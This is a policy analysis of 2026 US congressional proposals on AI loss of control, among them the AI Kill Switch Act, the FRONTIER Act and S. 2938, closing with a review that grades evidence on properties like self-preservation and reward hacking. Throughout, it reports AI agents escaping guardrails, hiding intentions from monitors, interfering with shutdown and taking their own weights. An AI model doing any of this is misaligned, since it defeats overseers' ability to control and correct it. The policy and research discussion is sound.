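Khanna also plans his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, it would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement, until federal guardrails are in place. It would also make it a crime to deploy AI models that destroy civilian populations, which the bill calls "crimes against humanity". Employees of AI companies could face criminal penalties for deploying unauthorised systems or disabling technical safeguards.

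Khanna's proposal is narrower than the Sanders–Casar Act because it prohibits only one capability, recursive self-improvement, and only temporarily. Singling out that capability makes sense if the worry is control. People who design a model at least have the chance to notice what they are building, and they lose some of that chance with each step they hand over to a machine. Samuel Hammond gave Congress much the same warning in 2025. But companies hand over the work gradually. A model that fixes bugs in training software is already helping to build its successor, so Khanna would have to define how much help is allowed.

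Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, has published a framework that builds on the Sanders–Casar proposal. He too would ban superintelligence, and he would also ban recursive self-improvement, set up an independent AI safety agency and make companies report breaches. His plan is therefore no narrower than the Act, though it emphasizes self-improvement. Casar also told reporters that targeting recursive self-improvement was a critical part of his bill, so the three proposals differ more in how much else they would prohibit than in the dangers they address. El-Sayed can't introduce a bill until he takes his seat in January.

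### "AI oligarchs"

Sanders and Casar say they want to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Their argument has all four parts of Entman's definition of a frame: the problem is uncontrollable machines, the cause is a handful of rich executives, the judgement is that those executives have been irresponsible, and the remedy is for the public to take the decision away from them.

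This ties an unfamiliar danger to large companies that many on the left already oppose. In June, Sanders had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, with the money going into a sovereign wealth fund. When he unveiled the Act, he talked about a "corrupt campaign finance system" through which AI companies were putting tens of millions of dollars into the midterms. A voter who finds superintelligence far-fetched can still object to a few companies deciding how everyone will live. That should help with people on the left who, as Axios notes, regard talk of an AI apocalypse as hype for the industry.

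The populist right has its own grievances against big technology companies. Sanders has joined Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, in opposing data centers, and both attended a conference on AI in September. But Bannon has no vote in Congress, and none of the legislators named as backing the Act (Sanders, Casar and Khanna) is a Republican. So far the framing seems to have won Sanders allies on the right for campaigning, but not for the Act.

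This framing also has drawbacks. Sanders tells the public not to trust the companies' leaders but relies on them for his evidence. The two positions are consistent, because an admission that damages the speaker is usually more believable than a boast. But if warnings of doom help sell AI, they don't damage the speaker and are weaker evidence. The framing may also put off insiders who want regulation but don't see their employers as villains. Some employees have backed the Act anyway, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

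Other possible allies have not backed the proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had called a moratorium "idiocy" in March.

The frame also only partly fits the danger. If humans cannot control a system, it makes little difference whether an oligarch or an elected government owns it. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", but these are two different problems, and taking the technology away from the wrong humans does not address the second.

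### Systems already on sale

Critics can object that the definition would outlaw products people already use. The earlier wording was open to this objection. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, Astra could "match" people across a broad range of tasks and would have been illegal under the summary published that day. The later wording covers only systems that exceed people across most domains, and it is much harder to argue that a model on sale does so.

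The precursor list is more of a problem. The sponsors say in their 23 September release that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. If those abilities are precursors, some existing systems have them. Any chatbot that can write a detective story can also write a convincing lie, so a ban on the capacity to "deceive humans", read literally, would cover nearly all chatbots.

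Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the sponsors could add that the list is meant to catch some existing models. The provision for removing capabilities would soften the effect, but only if developers can remove one ability without damaging others. Finding a security flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. A workable law would probably need to say how good a model has to be at each listed capability before the ban applies, and companies would then fight over those thresholds.

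### Development abroad

The most common objection in Washington is that a national ban would let China take the lead. Warner said in March that a moratorium "simply means China's going to move quicker". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His remark about other industries is an argument for compulsory rules over voluntary ones, but it does not address China.

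Sanders replies more directly that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders urged Trump to seek limits on AI with Xi Jinping, China's president. The Reagan precedent shows that rivals can agree to restrain a dangerous technology. Because that treaty bound both sides, the precedent supports the Act's treaty policy well but gives little support to a pause that the United States begins alone.

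A better defence of stopping first follows from Sanders's premise that nobody can control superintelligence. If so, a country gains nothing by building it before its rivals do. Warner's argument depends on the winner of the race being able to use what it has built, and this is the main point on which the two sides disagree. Even if Sanders is right, a ban in the United States would not stop a Chinese laboratory. It would gain time, and how much depends on the size of the American lead. Trump told the United Nations in September that the country was ahead "by a lot", which, if true, makes a temporary pause less risky than he thinks. A permanent ban would eventually outlast any lead, so unlike a temporary pause, it needs the treaty.

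### Checking a pause

Even a government that wanted to keep its word would have to show others that it was doing so. The 2023 open letter that Sanders quotes in his March bill called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". The Act would have the new department monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle, which might work for American companies that cooperate, but the department could not inspect a Chinese laboratory without China's consent.

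Compliance with Sanders's March bill would in some ways have been easier to check, because a data center is large and uses a great deal of electricity, and an inspector can see whether anyone is building one. The Act mostly prohibits capabilities, which nobody can see from outside and which developers often discover only by testing a finished model. According to the sponsors' own evidence, OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to find out what its agents had done on its own systems, and a foreign inspector with less access would hardly do better.

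The sponsors' best answer is that it is easier to check whether a company is training a very large model than to check what the model can do. This is a reason to prefer the pause, and the rule that companies submit plans before they start, over a ban that depends on measuring intelligence. But a company could make an existing model more capable without a large new training run, and an inspector who only looked for such runs would miss the change. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections", and Steinhauser for a deal between Trump and Xi that is "enforceable, verifiable". Neither phrase specifies what the inspectors would look at or what either country would have to let them see.

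## The case for powers to detect, report and shut down

A foreign inspector would struggle to find out what an AI model can do, and sometimes the company that built it does too. Several bills in Congress address that problem without asking anyone to stop building AI. They would require developers to allow outside testing of their models or to report when they lose control of one, and two of the bills would let an official order a company to shut a model down. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," said Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-wrote one of the bills, in a news report that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu posted as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). A supporter quoted in the sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), compares a kill switch to the brakes that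 allow a car to go fast. Sanders also talks about brakes, but he wants them applied to AI development now.

Much of the argument is about information. Chris Painter of METR told Hawley's September hearing that AI agents often work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A government that hears only what companies volunteer will know even less than the companies do. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies complains that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The coalition wants mandatory independent audits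 and safety standards set by the government.

The rest of the argument is that Congress can't write a law in the middle of an emergency, so somebody needs the authority beforehand. A legislator can accept this without believing that superintelligence is near, since an unused shutdown power does little harm. But the position assumes that somebody will notice a loss of control while an order can still help. If the first serious failure were what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control, nobody could act on a report of it.

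### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran and Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, according to its official entry (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill's text bears a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

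A company falls under the Act if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices, or it operates a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the system available to others, for instance as a hosted service.
- With its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

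The revenue has to come from the AI itself, so a retailer with billions in sales and a small AI service would be exempt, as would anyone offering a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A well-funded laboratory that had trained a powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt too. This is an odd gap in a bill about losing control of AI, because a model can escape control without having any customers. The Secretary could close the gap, since the Act requires the department to revise these definitions by rule every year. The yearly revision would also help with falling prices, which will otherwise bring equally capable models below the $100 million threshold.

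Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Under the Act, the Secretary would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a hospital that relies on the model.

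Most of these powers depend on the definition of a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
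- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives examples of that last item, including a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, or gets hold of its own weights without permission. Only one of the four kinds requires anyone to suffer harm, so the bill would cover many events that California's SB 53 does not. But an event does not count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so it is unclear whether an escape that began in a test, like the Hugging Face breach, would count.

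A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary determines that one has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and its activity data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress.

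The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general rules and $20 million a day for breaching its emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that defied an order for a year could owe $7.3 billion. A company isn't fined for trivial violations it corrects within 30 days.

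### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is much longer and imposes more day-to-day requirements on companies. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The two later split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Sources differ on when the FRONTIER Act was introduced, perhaps because its text is stamped 22 July. The action history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* gives 23 July, the same day the Kill Switch Act was introduced.

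The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model using the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations. Duties increase with the developer's size, measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion on AI development, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds, including the one for computing power, but not lower them. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that model under the Act.

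Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the plan is adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and could demand unredacted records. It would also assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a higher chance of disaster.

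The developer picks and pays its own auditors and verifiers, so they have a reason to keep it happy. The bill forbids financial ties between a developer and its auditor, and payments that depend on the audit's result. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has approved proves inadequate. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

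The list of incidents that developers must report closely follows SB 53, but without its condition that loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. The federal text reads only "Loss of control of such model" and does not define the phrase. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

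The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has two stages:

1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds that there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
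2. On a written finding that sets out the facts, the Secretary may issue a final order. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unlike those in the Kill Switch Act, these powers apply to any developer that has begun training a frontier model, even one with no revenue.

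The two bills also differ in when the government could act. The Kill Switch Act would require an incident to have already occurred, though a harmless one, such as a model interfering with a shutdown command, would be enough. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any incident, but only if the Secretary foresees harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Section 9 of the Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets state statutes including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws survive. State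 attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

In a release from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". Safety advocates responded fairly warmly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the text "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained, in statements collected by Capitol Releases. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. But by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements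 for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face breach. The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy for classified testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department oversees the national nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to classified work. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

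This is roughly mandatory testing before deployment, as people often describe it, but a developer may release a model that did badly, because the bill makes release conditional only on taking part and providing information. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) grants that the bill creates no formal power to regulate developers, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" and expects it to grow into a real one. It also points out that the bill contains no new funding. That would make things difficult for the department, which would have to hire people able to test the world's most advanced software.

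The testers would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include threats to critical infrastructure, the erosion of civil liberties or of healthy labour markets, "scheming behavior" (a system deceiving the people who run it) and a "loss-of-control scenario". S. 2938 defines the last of these broadly, in the words Stix and colleagues quote, but such an incident triggers no report or order under the bill. The testers would use the definition to decide what to look for, and a loose definition does less harm in a research programme than in an emergency power. Lieu and Moran use the same phrase in the Kill Switch Act, where such a scenario can lead to a shutdown, but they narrowed its definition to the pursuit of unintended goals.

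The department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. So Hawley and Blumenthal mainly want evidence, and leave the harder decisions for later. Hawley complained in a release from his Senate office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), that AI's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported".

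The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) for creating an institution that could keep track of a fast-changing field. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the White House was already warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China.

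### Liability, standards and other proposals

Hawley's other bill, with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, is the liability bill he announced the day before his September hearing. It would require proof of recklessness, so it is milder than the rules for ordinary manufacturers that he cited at the hearing, since American product liability often doesn't require the victim to show that the maker was careless. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat circulated a separate draft on 7 October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

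Mark Warner, who had dismissed a moratorium as "idiocy", also wants federal oversight. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), he argues that the country can do so without losing the race to China. His October bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, has two other Democratic sponsors, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes it as part of a push for stronger oversight at a time when industry leaders were warning about rogue agents and voters were growing more anxious about AI. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that by 1 October a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill of Warner's, which may have been an earlier version of this one.

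On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework listing what an AI law should contain, though it is not yet a bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. The risks covered include loss of human control and agents escaping secure test environments. Independent auditors would check that developers met the federal safeguards before release, and developers would report any loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell also wants a secure line to China, modelled on the Cold War's red phone, for AI incidents that could threaten either country. Her list matters more than most because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could return as its chair in January, now that her party has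 won the Senate.

Senate negotiators were also working on a bill in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Senate left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

| Proposal | Trigger | Authority | Remedy | Status at 4 December 2026 |
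|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident, outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Report within 15 days; order to restrict or shut down a model | Introduced 23 July 2026; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Duties by developer size; orders on "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Department | Audits; reports within 72 hours; temporary suspension of development, release or use | Introduced 23 July 2026; Trahan rewriting it |
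| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Training above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Compulsory evaluation programme; no release without taking part | Introduced 29 September 2025; sent to Senate Commerce Committee |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Harm from reckless design or deployment | Courts | Damages; criminal penalties for hacking | Announced 29 September 2026; not enacted |
| Cantwell's framework | AI systems capable of catastrophic harm | Standards agency and independent auditors | Federal standards, audits before release, incident reports | Published 7 October 2026; no bill |

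Like the Sanders–Casar Act, these bills will lapse in January unless they pass first, but their sponsors will have some potential allies when they try again. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs with two Democrats and which plans to look into why AI systems malfunction.

### From description to remedy

Rep. Ted Lieu called the Hugging Face breach "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" in a post quoted in a news report from his office. If the problem is a runaway model, the obvious response is to stop it, and whether its developer was careful hardly matters. The Kill Switch Act accordingly lets the Secretary order a shutdown without finding anyone at fault.

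Seeing AI as an unsafe product leads legislators to propose inspection before sale, as in the testing programme in S. 2938 and the pre-release audits in Cantwell's framework. This framing draws attention to release, but an AI system can do damage inside the company that is still testing it. S. 2938 partly addresses this by requiring a developer to join the programme once it takes steps to begin training, but its ban applies only to giving people outside the company access.

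Treating the same event as a security breach favours rapid reporting, so that officials can warn others and find the cause. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline matches the one Congress set in 2022 for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the Act's list of incidents starts with unauthorised access to model weights. Lieu and Moran talk of rogue machines, but they also assigned their shutdown switch to the cybersecurity agency. A company has good reason to seek help when it is the victim of an ordinary breach, but if the intruder is its own model, its report may become the first evidence in a lawsuit against it.

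Hawley sees a negligent company, so his remedy is a lawsuit. This requires no new agency, and no official has to predict which model will fail. But a lawsuit depends on there being a victim, a court and a company with enough money to pay, so it works much better after a hospital system crashes than after a catastrophe.

The fit between how legislators describe the risk and the remedy they propose doesn't show that the description came first. Senator Hawley has sponsored both a testing bill and a liability bill, so one legislator can evidently frame much the same worry in two ways. Almost any of these descriptions could lead someone to support the FRONTIER Act, which combines audits, reports and emergency orders.

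### Once a model has been copied

A shutdown order works on computers that the company controls. But a model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Copies may exist outside the company's control because the developer published the weights, someone stole them, or the model copied itself to other computers.

Lieu and Moran anticipated some of this. Their bill counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as loss of control, and it directs the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when deciding whom to cover. But the order goes to "the covered entity at issue", which cannot delete copies of the weights from other people's servers. Under the FRONTIER Act, unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It binds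 the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. This would stop a company from relabelling a suspended model and carrying on, though it probably wouldn't stop someone who had already downloaded the weights and works alone.

Supporters can reply that the leading American models mostly run on servers their developers own or rent, where a shutdown order would work. Running a copy of such a model at scale takes expensive chips, most of which are in large data centers whose owners could look for the copy. None of these bills clearly requires a firm that only rents out chips to look for such copies. S. 2938 comes closest, since it calls for proposals from the Energy Department on continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing.

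The reply holds only if the response is fast. Someone can copy a file in hours, but the Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for a report. Even the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin only when the developer has reason to believe something went wrong, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to reach that point. Better monitoring inside companies would probably help more than broader shutdown powers. For models whose weights the developer has published, the objection seems right. No order can recall those models, so any useful check has to come before publication. S. 2938 treats open-source release as deployment, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a release in advance.

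### Emergency powers in the wrong hands

An official with the power to shut down dangerous models could also use it to punish a company that has displeased the president. The Kill Switch Act is rather vulnerable to this abuse. Under the bill, a system that hides an "intention" from a monitoring mechanism has caused a covered incident even if nothing else happens, so a Secretary who wanted a pretext might easily find one. The order must be proportionate and Congress gets a report, but the bill sets no date on which an order ends.

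The FRONTIER Act includes more safeguards against abuse. Orders expire, the Secretary must publish final ones, and Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same conduct without materially different facts. Even so, a company could not get ordinary judicial review of a provisional order until a final order replaced it, although it could still bring a constitutional claim. A developer suspended for up to 45 days might lose its lead over a competitor.

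The word "imminent" may also protect companies less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. A Secretary could therefore argue that the risk only has to exist today, even if the disaster is years away. A court might well reject that reading, but the bill would be safer if it specified how soon the harm had to be expected.

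The Act's exclusivity clause is the best reply to this objection. Nobody in the federal government, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue to block any other attempt. Without such a law, a president who wanted to stop a model would look for an older power, which might have fewer conditions. The clause covers only actions taken in substantial part on that ground, so it wouldn't help a company whose model the government restricted for another stated reason. It would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both texts as written, Homeland Security could not order a shutdown on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act doesn't mention the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

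Another danger is that nobody uses the power. Under both bills the Secretary "may" act, and an administration that wants American companies to move fast could ignore a warning. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary has no duty to act. State attorneys general who had opted in would also receive the referral, so a failure to act would be hard to hide.

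## The case against legislating on alarm

An administration could also leave an emergency power unused because it doesn't believe there is an emergency. On 14 September 2026 President Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He also complained in the post that China was pressing ahead, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

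He was making three objections: rules would make the United States lose its lead, the danger is imaginary, and the people who warn of it have other motives. The objections don't depend on one another. A senator can take the danger seriously and still fear China more, and a civil rights campaigner can distrust AI executives and want much stricter laws than they do.

### China as the danger

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, put innovation first in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face breach. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* describes his plan to regulate AI with a "light" touch and his "sandbox" bill, which would let companies seek decade-long waivers from federal regulations. "America is in an AI race with China," he told a hearing. His view matters more because Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938, is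 before his committee. After the breach, House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The best case for putting the AI race first accepts that AI may be dangerous. If somebody will build very capable systems whatever Congress does, a law that slows American companies will only change who builds them. The new leader may then be a company that American courts can't fine and Congress can't summon. Congress also rarely revises its laws, so a definition it adopted out of alarm could bind developers long after the technology had changed.

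The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A ban on training new models would slow American developers, but a company can report an escaped agent within 72 hours and keep training. Trump's example of overregulation was Google's plan to build a large plant in Finland, which he blamed on the difficulty of getting permits in the United States. The bills on testing models and reporting incidents don't deal with building permits. Finland is also in the European Union, whose AI Act is stricter than any federal AI law in the United States, so strict AI law doesn't seem to have deterred Google.

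Cruz, Johnson and Trump object to alarm, but the argument about racing China also relies on it. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump wrote in another September post, quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). In November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that a Chinese lead would put the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns*. On this account, losing the race would do enormous and perhaps permanent damage, so the country has to act before anyone can say how likely that is. Sanders reasons in much the same way about superintelligence. Someone who asks for proof that AI could escape human control should presumably also ask for proof that incident reporting would give China the lead.

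The frame also has domestic villains. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings*, Trump called people who warn about AI "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" who would turn out to be working against American interests. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found similar language in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen. He treats stagnation, fear and regulation as the enemy and often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". The tone evidently didn't originate with Trump, but Oldenburg and Papyshev chose this one essay to represent everyone who wants faster AI development, and a single text can't show how widely others share its tone.

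Trump also told *60 Minutes* that China "has no guardrails" except whatever President Xi decides. That is wrong as a description of Chinese law, which since 2023 has required security assessments of many AI services offered to the public. Those rules mostly concern political content, though, so he may still be right that Chinese law does little about the risk of losing control of AI.

### Trump on stopping AI

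Trump has never said that AI doesn't need a kill switch. When a Fox Business interviewer asked him in April 2026 whether there should be one, he agreed that something like it should exist but didn't explain how it would work or who would control it (Arora, 2026, *Donald Trump flags AI risks, says a 'kill switch' should exist*). A few days before the "hoax" post, he said that we "always have something to stop them", which Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, took as a hint at the same technology.

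Trump then wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He later signed a voluntary safety accord with the largest AI companies. By 14 October he was telling a rally in Arizona that AI can become "too super" and that people have to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*.

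These remarks are consistent if Trump thinks that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous system and that the president already can. As an example, he told *60 Minutes* that his administration had heard an AI executive was "doing something bad" and told him to kiss his wife good night because he was going to jail in the morning. The executive then "totally changed everything", Trump said. He named neither the person nor the offence, so outsiders cannot check the story.

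Even if the threat worked, it would be a poor substitute for a statute. It can frighten an executive into stopping deliberate wrongdoing, but if an agent escapes by accident, there may be no crime to threaten anyone with. Companies also can't tell in advance what a president will object to, and the next president may object to something else. Not all Republicans share Trump's confidence. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act that would have required developers to install a shutdown mechanism, but the Senate blocked it in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

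### What the studies show

On 15 September, Johnson told reporters that by a hoax Trump had meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", as quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. "We've all seen this movie before," Johnson said. "A catastrophe is created. The media gets spun up." He was answering warnings like that of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

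This makes the claim much narrower than Trump's, because extinction could be far off even if agents hack companies. Johnson is right that many confident predictions of doom have failed, but that record is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would be left to observe a correct prediction of human extinction.

A more careful sceptic would say that researchers have not yet shown that AI systems have the abilities and tendencies needed for a serious loss of control, and that Congress can't write a sensible rule against something nobody understands. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best support for this argument, although it doesn't make the argument itself. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling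 for a pause, so any bias would probably lead them to overstate the evidence for loss of control.

They read the literature on how people might lose control of AI and extracted eight properties that an AI system would need or that would make the danger worse. They then graded 19 studies of those properties. Because some studies covered more than one property, this gave 25 separate assessments. Three of the authors scored each assessment as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on three counts:

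- *construct validity*, whether the test measures the property it claims to measure;
- *content validity*, whether it covers the whole property or only a narrow part;
- *external validity*, whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

They settled most disagreements by majority vote. A study with any insufficient score counted as "speculative". If most of a study's scores were doubtful, it made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its findings. A study needed at least two reasonable scores to make the property "highly" plausible or implausible. They then combined the studies of each property, and repeated the exercise to see what a stricter or more generous scorer would have concluded.

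| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Judgement | Strict scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
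| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training scores it | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
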